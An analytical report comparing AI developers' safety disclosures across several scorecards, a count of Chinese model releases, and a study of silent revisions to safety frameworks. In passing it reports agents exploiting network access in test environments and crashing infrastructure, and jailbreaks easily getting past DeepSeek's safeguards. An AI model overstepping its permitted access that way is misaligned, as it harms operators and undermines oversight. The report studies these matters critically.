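The comparison by headquarters groups together four companies from China, France and Israel that have little in common except that they are not American. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their English-language searches and American assumptions may have disadvantaged foreign companies, although a Chinese speaker did extra searches for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

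#### Forum members in the middle

The Forum members that led the White House study did no better than average in the Index. Of the five that took part, four finished fourth to seventh and Meta finished ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

That is plausible for a company that worries about headlines, but it does not explain why xAI and Alibaba, which are also large, finished near the bottom. The scores by topic suggest a simpler explanation. Forum members did much worse than other companies on data and computing, where they have secrets to protect, and slightly better on usage policies, where they have large legal and policy teams to do the writing.

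Forum members satisfied 46% of the indicators about risks and built-in safeguards, compared with 28% for the other companies. OpenAI satisfied seven of these ten indicators and Writer only four, even though Writer's total score was more than twice OpenAI's. A ranking by total score would therefore mislead a reader who wanted to know which companies disclose the most about safety.

Safety disclosure was still uncommon. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that companies can use good capability results to sell a model, but publishing risk results may help someone sue them.

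### Companies that refused, and companies that worked at their answers

The Index team asked 23 companies to submit reports on themselves, and seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team scored six others from public documents and left out the remaining ten. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

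One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The three highest scorers all do so, which weakens this argument.

It also casts some doubt on the Index's strongest result. If companies that sell to businesses took part only when they expected to do well, the four in the sample are not typical. Adding one more such company with a score of 20 would lower the group's average from 68 to 58.

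In the unravelling models, readers assume the worst about a company that refuses to answer. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia apparently did not expect refusing to harm them much. It may even have helped them avoid a poor ranking, since the team scored only a minority of the companies that did not submit reports.

The companies that did take part raised their scores through extra effort. After the team sent them their provisional marks, they corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and scores rose by about 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, without which it would have finished almost level with Anthropic instead of 20 points ahead.

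Some of this is real disclosure, because the Index publishes the companies' answers. But a company may disclose different things to the public than to people who ask 100 specific questions and give it a week to improve its score. The team tried to separate the two with six indicators that depend on material anyone could find, such as a change log or the model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, compared with 3.5 for the others, so they were probably somewhat more open to begin with.

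Writing a report also overlaps with selling to businesses, because all four business-focused companies wrote one. Among the nine companies with consumer apps, the three that wrote reports averaged 36 and the six that did not averaged 25, a gap of about 11 points, compared with 29 points across all companies. Among the seven companies that wrote reports, the four that sell to businesses averaged 68 and the other three averaged 36, so selling to businesses is linked to a larger gap of about 32 points.

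### Ratings of safety frameworks

The third scorecard rates promises about future models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rated the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

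| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal. A framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so any company could improve its score largely by borrowing from other companies' frameworks. All 12 companies scored poorly on stating how much risk they would accept, and almost none described how they would look for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet.

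Forum members again did better, averaging 24% against 14% for the rest. The exception is G42, an Abu Dhabi company with state investors, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and a company advised by its examiner has an obvious advantage. G42's rank is therefore very weak evidence about whether state ownership affects how detailed a company's framework is.

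Selling mainly to businesses does not seem to be linked to higher scores. Cohere, which does so, came last, and IBM is not among the 12 companies, although it signed the Seoul commitments. Cohere's framework sets aside radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves, on the grounds that research on them is still immature. Its customers may not object, so demand from businesses may lead a company to disclose more about its product without making it more open about catastrophic risk.

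A framework can also score better than the company's conduct deserves, because Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of the frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, and it still received twice Cohere's score. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether the promised procedures were any good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to be useful.

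Their ranking differs from others for the same reason. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific threats and makes fewer conditional promises. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Which results hold across the scorecards

The table shows the ten companies that either have a score in all three scorecards or appear in at least two and help to show where the results diverge.

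| Company | White House commitments | Transparency Index | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Declined | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not rated |
| Nvidia | 50% | Declined | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | Declined | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 16% |

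IBM ranked seventh of 16 companies in the White House study and first of 13 in the Index. Its practices may have changed in between, but the different questions are enough to explain much of the gap. In the White House study, companies earned points for attacking their own models to find flaws, and IBM earned none there. The Index included questions about data and computing, and IBM answered all of them.

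Anthropic and OpenAI score well on safety in all three scorecards. They led the White House study and the framework ratings, and only IBM satisfied more of the Index's ten indicators on risks and safeguards. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the scorers read many of the same documents and two of the scorecards share authors.

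The two companies also share too many traits for researchers to tell which trait matters. Both are private American companies with frontier models that belong to the Forum, began with a public mission about safe AI, and sell to consumers and businesses. A fourth or fifth scorecard would not solve this problem, because the same few companies would appear in each. A better test would follow one company as a single trait changed, for example Meta or Amazon before and after joining the Forum in May 2024.

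Newer scores would not remove the problem either, and few exist. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a one-off, and the framework ratings predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The 2025 edition of the Transparency Index was still current on 13 October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent check, although it grades safety practices as well as disclosure. The index covers nine companies and uses both public data and information the companies supply, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe) failed.

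Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU, which has the most extensive AI law, and signed the whole Code of Practice. Part of the explanation is that the EU's rules send most safety information to the AI Office, where people grading companies for a public scorecard cannot read it.

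## Counts comparing Chinese and American developers

The scorecards cover very few Chinese companies, with two in the Transparency Index and none in the White House study or the framework ratings. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published a much larger count, covering 857 Chinese models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Of these models, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result.

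### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news article about the report, the researchers collected 741 models made for products and 116 made for research. They recorded when each model became public, its licence and whether anyone could download its weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

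A result had to be a number or a substantive finding on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek states in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this did not count because a reader cannot connect the statement to a test of a particular model.

The table combines the totals with the timing figures in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article from a Russian computer security site.

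| Releases | Number | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Result published by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result published, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not explained in press accounts | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 unexplained releases may be borderline cases, such as models with a vague statement about safety that did not meet the standard. Even if all 13 had qualified, the share with a result would have risen only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

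The median delay for the 16 late results was 42 days, and the longest was 349 days. A customer who chose a model in its first month usually would not have had these results.

The nine results available by launch also covered little. Antipov reports that only four covered how the model behaves, and only three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

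Antipov found no published results for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and calls this the most noticeable gap. The 7% with results is still about twice the share for all releases. Reasoning models are newer and more capable than most of the other models in the count, so Chinese developers may be disclosing somewhat more about the models that matter most, though still very little.

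### Every size and version counts separately

SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately, so a safety test published for the main model did not count for the others. Suppose a developer releases a model in eight sizes, each with a raw version for programmers and a finished version for chat, making 16 releases. If it publishes a thorough safety test of just the largest chat version, its disclosure rate is 1 in 16, or 6%. A rival that publishes the same test for its only model has a rate of 100%.

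Counting each version separately is reasonable because a small version may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the large one, so a test of the large version is of little use to people using the small one. But the method makes companies that release many versions look secretive. Companies also differ in how they name their models. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank them on safety.

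A count by model family would give a higher figure than 3.6%, perhaps several times higher, but it would probably still find that most families had no published result. For half of the 857 releases to be covered, each of the 31 results would have to apply to about 14 releases, with no overlap. Some of Alibaba's model families are that large, but it is unlikely that all 31 results came from families of that size. For the nine results available by launch to cover half of the releases, each would have to apply to about 48.

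The starting date also lowers the figure. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and few developers anywhere published much of this kind before then. Counting each year separately would be more informative. Removing the 116 research models would change the figure less. Even if none of them had a result, the share among the remaining 741 would be only 4.2%.

### There is no American figure

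SemiAnalysis did not calculate a percentage for American developers, so its 3.6% figure for Chinese developers cannot show how large the gap between the two countries is. The American figure would be below 100%, because many American releases would also fail under SemiAnalysis's rules. A fair count would include every size of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, along with OpenAI's speech and search models. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

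Comparing only flagship models avoids most of these problems. The 2025 Transparency Index did this, with one model per company. Three of its nine American companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and neither of its two Chinese companies did. But the comparison is too small to show a national difference, because a random pick of three of those 11 companies would include no Chinese company about half the time.

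In the same index, DeepSeek's total score was just above Meta's and well above xAI's. The American companies averaged 43, while DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 29, but excluding IBM halves the gap.

The difference is clearer for tests of dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released safety documents with some of their major models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent cards cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis could not find coverage of all three for any frontier text model from a major Chinese developer. This is good evidence of a gap between the leading American and Chinese companies, but weaker evidence about the average developer in either country, because xAI and Meta have disclosed much less than the American leaders.

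### Other comparisons

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, checked whether 30 companies published threat reports, which describe how criminals or foreign governments have tried to misuse a company's products. It found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese companies published them.

The think tank treats AI as a matter of American national security, which helps explain why it chose this kind of document. Threat reports from American companies often accuse hackers linked to China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company that published a similar report might have to accuse or embarrass its own government, so it has a much stronger reason not to publish one. Companies that release their weights also have less to report, because they cannot see what people do with a model that runs on the users' own computers. The absence of Chinese threat reports is therefore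 weak evidence about whether Chinese companies would publish other safety information, such as the results of a jailbreak test.

The 2025 AI Agent Index covered five Chinese agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), one of which had a published safety framework. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share among Chinese agents could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. A framework is a policy rather than a test result, so this figure cannot be combined with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%.

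The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is the most useful comparison of companies from both countries because its reviewers ask the same questions about each one. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The December edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were well ahead of the other five companies, two American and three Chinese, which all had grades in the D range. Z.ai placed between xAI and Meta.

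That edition also gave Chinese companies credit for some practices that domestic rules require. This is reasonable for an index of how safely companies operate, but it makes the grades harder to use as evidence of voluntary disclosure, since a company can earn the credit just by obeying the law. American companies' grades now have the same problem, since those companies can earn credit for documents that California requires.

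One company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade in the summer 2026 edition, so the Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. Among the American companies, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth in about seven months, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. These individual movements deserve little weight because the two companies' December grades were so close that small changes could have reordered them, but both editions show a large spread among American companies.

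### Are Chinese developers judged by Western standards?

Defenders of Chinese developers argue that these comparisons use Western standards. They say a Chinese company reports to officials, who decide whether its product is safe enough, and has no tradition of publishing its own policies and test results. The Future of Life Institute accepted part of this argument in its summer 2025 edition, noting that voluntary self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already had rules for advanced AI.

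ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes one of the other channels, a filing with China's internet regulator that includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages. It counts over 6,000 filings. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes another, in which a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), invites companies to submit their models for testing, then issues certificates and publicises results.

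The argument is a good reason not to treat the 813 releases as untested. It is a less convincing explanation of why companies published so little, because SemiAnalysis's standard was not especially Western. A company could meet it with a result on refusals, privacy or harmful output, without testing for loss of control or sharing American worries about catastrophe. These topics overlap with what Chinese officials ask about: the regulator's filing covers 31 categories of risk, including violence and discrimination. A company could have copied one refusal rate into the model card from an assessment it had already prepared.

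The company might still have had reasons not to publish its results. The filing also covers political sensitivity, and a Chinese company would gain little abroad by publicizing how reliably its model avoids forbidden subjects. But it could have published the results on violence or privacy without the political ones.

The filings also matter for Dye's model, because a company that had to test its chatbot before launch must have some results. As with the EU's duty to evaluate, a lack of results cannot explain its silence. This applies only to models behind public services in China, and many of the 857 releases were probably downloadable versions that never needed a filing of their own. DeepSeek, for example, has only three filings but has released many more models.

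The argument about standards is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because Chinese rules do not require companies to test for them. Some companies may do so anyway. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs such tests before each release without telling outsiders. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests at less than one in five. Neither the claim nor the estimate is strong evidence, and outsiders cannot settle the question while DeepSeek publishes nothing about such tests.

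Percentages can also hide some unusually frank Chinese disclosures. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Lingua Sinica complains that DeepSeek buried the figure, though a company interested only in flattering results would have left it out. DeepSeek says a separate risk control system fixes the problem, but the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, had little trouble getting past the safeguards on DeepSeek's own website.

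Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives other examples in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Colville reports that Chinese companies' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed internal infrastructure. A safety researcher may learn more from one such account than from a table of refusal rates, but each account adds at most one to a count of releases.

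### What could explain the gap

#### Language of search

Researchers who search mainly in English may miss documents in Chinese, and results on a testing institute's website may not appear in a model card. This could explain some of the missing disclosures but probably not most of them. SemiAnalysis would have had to overlook about 400 results for the true share to reach half. Foreign users would also have trouble finding results that specialist researchers missed, so some apparent search errors may reflect a real difference in intended audience.

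#### Distance from the frontier

The capability gap between Chinese and American models does not fully explain why Chinese developers publish fewer safety results. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and a company with a weaker model has fewer dangerous capabilities to test for. But American companies published results for much weaker models years ago. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Chinese flagships of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was. If Chinese developers disclosed as much as American ones did about equally capable models, the count would have found many more results.

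The lag might still affect how developers see their responsibilities. A company that releases the second or third model with a given hacking ability may think its release adds little danger, since attackers can already use the first. That argument is less persuasive when the first model is closed and monitored and the later one is free to download.

#### Resources

According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Several people interviewed for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing. These interviewees have an interest in blaming the restrictions, but Chinese developers do face a shortage of chips.

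Lack of money may limit how many tests a company can run, but it is a poor explanation for publishing nothing. It should affect start-ups most. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. That pressure could explain why some results came weeks after launch. But Z.ai came closer to a full dangerous-capability assessment than the other three start-ups, and closer than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have large incomes from other businesses. Outside China, AI21 Labs is also small, and it published the results of its risk tests at release.

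#### Open weights

Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. This affects the count because companies that release weights tend to publish many sizes and versions. Releasing weights may also make developers less willing to publish bad results, because they cannot recall the weights.

In the Transparency Index, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had similar scores, although Meta is American and the other two are Chinese. All three release the weights of their flagship models, which suggests that some of the apparent national difference may be a difference in how companies release models. Three companies are too few to establish this, and IBM, which also releases its weights, scored about three times as high.

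SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available, so its data could provide a better test. Several of the nine companies have released both open and closed models. If a company publishes results for its closed models but not its open ones, nationality cannot explain the difference. A researcher would need to compare open flagships with closed flagships, because otherwise the many small open versions would determine the result.

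#### Regulation and state ties

Asia Society reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. A company with that attitude would prepare only what officials require. China's binding rules do not require companies to publish tests of dangerous capabilities, so the low count is to be expected.

The absence of a duty to publish cannot be the whole explanation, because no American law required system cards before 2026 either, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still published them. What a company expects to gain from publishing may matter more. In the United States, a company could use a voluntary system card to help persuade legislators that a strict law was unnecessary, whereas a Chinese company can make its case to the regulator in private.

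State ties may also move disclosures out of public view. Z.ai posted a list of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3 on its website, saying all of them were already public. Colville reports that the company later removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as evidence that disclosure in China depends on the government. That is plausible, but Z.ai may have had other reasons, and the list covered flaws in other people's software, not risks of the model itself.

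The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published a detailed safety framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The laboratory is not among the nine companies SemiAnalysis studied, and it depends less on sales than they do. Its framework shows that Chinese institutions can publish such documents, so state control alone does not explain the companies' silence.

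#### Audience

Having foreign users should lead developers to disclose more about safety when those users are customers who can ask for evidence. Chinese models have many foreign users, but someone who downloads free weights signs no contract and has little power to demand a safety report. A foreign bank paying for a hosted service can refuse to buy unless it gets a report. National counts cannot distinguish these two kinds of foreign use, because they treat a model with a million foreign downloads the same as one sold only in China.

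The counts also cannot show whether developers publish because of their audience or because of the law. American developers answer to American legislators, journalists and corporate customers, and Chinese developers answer mostly to Chinese officials and buyers, so audience and law both differ between the two countries. A comparison within one Chinese company would be more informative. If Alibaba published fuller safety results for models it sold to foreign businesses than for equally capable models it sold only in China, the difference would suggest that customers, rather than nationality, were the reason.

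## Changes over time, before and after disclosure rules

Following the same company over time avoids some of the problems of comparing companies from different countries. Meta's score in the Transparency Index halved between 2024 and 2025. The company was American, publicly listed and controlled by its founder in both years, so the explanation must be something that did change, such as its strategy, its model, the pressure on it or how the Index measured it.

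### The Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025

The average Index score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The Index team changed its method each time, so the rise and fall may not mean that developers became more open and then less so.

In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies on what they had already published. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. On average, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise in the average score therefore came from companies answering when asked. They did disclose more, but this is weak evidence that they had become more willing to publish unprompted.

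Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Fifty-five were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. A few became easier, such as one that required companies to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. No one can tell how much of the fall these changes caused without rescoring the 2024 reports on the new indicators.

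The 2025 Index also covered a different set of companies, which accounts for most of the fall in the average score. Nine of its 13 companies had also taken part in 2024, and they averaged 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Wan and colleagues give the change in score for every returning company except AI21 Labs. Those eight lost just under 6 points on average, while the Index average fell by 17.

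Mistral fell furthest, by 37 points to 18, and Meta fell by 29 points to 31. Meta's fall is better evidence of a real change, because Meta wrote its own report in both years and lost at least eight points in each of the Index's three parts. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the Index team had to rely on public documents. Mistral's flagship also changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

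Other companies' scores rose, IBM's by 31 points and Writer's by 16. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later, although both are listed American companies that release their flagship models' weights. A pressure on the whole industry can't explain why the gap grew. Selling to businesses can't fully explain IBM's high score either, because IBM already sold to businesses in 2024, when it scored barely higher than Meta. It might still explain part of the score if the new questions suited companies with business customers.

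The six companies that have appeared in all three editions scored on average 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI were the two most open of the six in 2023 and the two least open in 2025.

### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of a decline in disclosure comes from companies that disclosed a fact about one model and then withheld the same kind of fact about its successor. The table gives the main examples from Wan and colleagues.

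| Company | Subject | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Computing, energy and carbon from training | Figures or ranges for all three | No figures |
| OpenAI | Who supplies its computing | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Chips used in training | Type and number | Type and total hours, but not the number |
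| Meta | Behaviour the model should avoid | Three categories, with examples | Nothing |
| OpenAI | How it enforces its usage rules | Reviewers, automated detection, warnings and bans | A brief remark about refusing image requests |

Four of the six concern data and computing. This is information rivals could use, so these four fit the proprietary cost explanation. The last two are closer to safety disclosure. A competitor would seem to gain little from learning which topics Llama 4 should avoid, particularly when Meta had already published such a list for Llama 2. Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4, so it may have dropped the whole report rather than decided to hide this part.

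These examples show that companies sometimes withdraw information, but not how often. Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not count the gains and losses on the nine unchanged indicators. A company can also withdraw particular facts and still be fairly open overall. AI21 Labs finished third that year, and its total score fell only slightly.

### How Zhu measured revisions to safety frameworks

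Safety frameworks allow a more exact comparison, because a reader can set a company's old promises beside its new ones. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit, along with each company's own account of its changes, such as a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked).

Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, classifying each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. A change was material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, how firm it was or what would follow from a bad test result.

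For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn about it. A change was announced if the account revealed it and its direction, partly announced if the account mentioned the subject but not how it had changed, and silent if the account did not mention it. Google DeepMind partly announced a change in September 2025. Its threshold for dangerous automation of AI research had given a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. The company removed that figure, but wrote in its blog post only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

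The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%.

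The result depends on how finely one divides a document. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions only one, the other two changes count as silent. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Long explanations did not make disclosure much more complete. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced or only partly announced. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates of such changes, though eight pairs are too few to establish this.

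### Did the frameworks get weaker?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Only eight were relocations, so they hardly affect this figure. The 75% also includes 54 changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, all of which Zhu counted as weakenings. Leaving these 54 out of the total lowers the share to 70%.

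The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments. Including them, slightly less than half of all material changes were weakenings, removals or relocations. Meta's April 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments. The frameworks therefore lost much of their earlier strictness but gained much new text, and a simple count can't show whether the new commitments make up for what was lost.

Zhu bases the argument for decoupling on the difference noted earlier. Under the strict standard, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings (including removals and relocations), compared with 52% of strengthenings.

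That inference is less secure because the gap almost disappears under the lenient standard, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had changed when it was a weakening. The gap under the strict standard also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, whose accounts fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent under that standard. This is therefore weak evidence of decoupling across the industry, though it may occur at some companies.

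Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to do the first round of coding and check it, then reviewed the disputed cases. No second person coded the changes independently. On a sample of 50 changes, two other Claude models agreed well with the final codes on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed less well on whether the company had announced the change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

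The strict rate is fairly robust to this problem, falling from 67% to 64% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so it is much less reliable. All the coding models also came from one of the companies under study, and a second developer's model would have been a useful check.

### Anthropic's redlines and xAI's missing accounts

Anthropic published redlines for five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in Zhu's list. A redline marks every edit, so its silent revision rate is zero by definition. To check what a redline adds, Zhu traced one small revision in full. The redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history published with it omitted or only partly announced two of them. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, and Anthropic did not publish one for its largest recent revision, in February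 2026.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. It therefore has no silent revision rate, much as a company that published no pollution figures scored zero for selective disclosure in Marquis and Toffel's study. A ranking by this measure would leave out the company that explained the least.

xAI was silent about its revisions, but a smaller share of the changes to its existing commitments were weakenings (about 65%, compared with 78% for the other six developers). Whether a company explains its revisions seems to be separate from whether it weakens its commitments.

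Companies can also change a document without changing its version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another text, also labelled version 1.1, which no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most capable existing ones.

### New documents around the California law

Several developers published new documents around when California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. On 30 December, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the statute's term. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 but kept its Preparedness Framework.

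The law probably caused at least some of this, judging by the dates and the wording. Anthropic already had a safety policy and had no other obvious reason to write a second one thirteen days before the deadline. But the law may have changed the form of disclosure more than the amount. Five of the twelve developers, including Amazon and Nvidia, still had only one labelled version in Zhu's collection in September 2026. Some of the five may be too small for the law to cover, and an older framework may already satisfy it.

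Promises can also move from a voluntary policy to a separate compliance document. Anthropic's earlier policy described its plans for security audits in some detail, including sampling controls and hiring renowned experts to attack its systems. Anthropic removed these plans from the policy in February 2026, and its compliance framework now contains a shorter statement that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. In its account of the revision, Anthropic did not connect the removal to the statement in the framework.

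### Who signed the EU Code

In December 2025 the 13 companies in the Transparency Index divided as follows over the EU's optional Code of Practice:

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| The whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |
| The safety chapter only | xAI |
| None of it | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney |

Microsoft, which did not take part in the Index, also signed. The American companies that signed do not differ consistently in size or foreign sales from those that refused. Writer, a small company, signed everything, while Meta refused to sign any part despite its very large European business.

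The Code has had some visible influence on what companies write. Wan and colleagues note that Google's September 2025 framework added harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks named in the Code. Anthropic added tiers for the same risk to its compliance framework in March 2026. These additions, both made within eight months of the Code's publication, are better evidence of legal influence than a general similarity between the companies' documents.

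Signing has not guaranteed that a company will explain changes to its framework publicly. Signatories must give the AI Office a changelog with each update. xAI accepted the safety chapter, but Zhu found no public explanation of the 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision. xAI may have explained them to the AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, but the statute does not define "material modification", and Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

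Meta also published a longer framework, even though it had refused to sign the EU code of practice. It may have written the additions for California, whose law applies whether or not Meta signs the code.

No published data yet show what happened after EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content should eventually raise Transparency Index scores, because Wan and colleagues matched several indicators to the EU's template. They expected the effect to appear from the 2026 edition onwards.

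### Promises that companies cut back

Companies weakened some prominent promises while the new rules were being introduced, but they had weakened others before then. The table lists examples from both periods.

| Company and date | Earlier promise | Later version | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause development if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | No |
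| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if security is inadequate | Delay only while it has a significant lead over rivals | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Every twelve months | Partly |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release high-risk models | Release them if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |
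| xAI, June 2026 | Keep dishonest answers below half on a named test | General risk criteria without that figure | No account |

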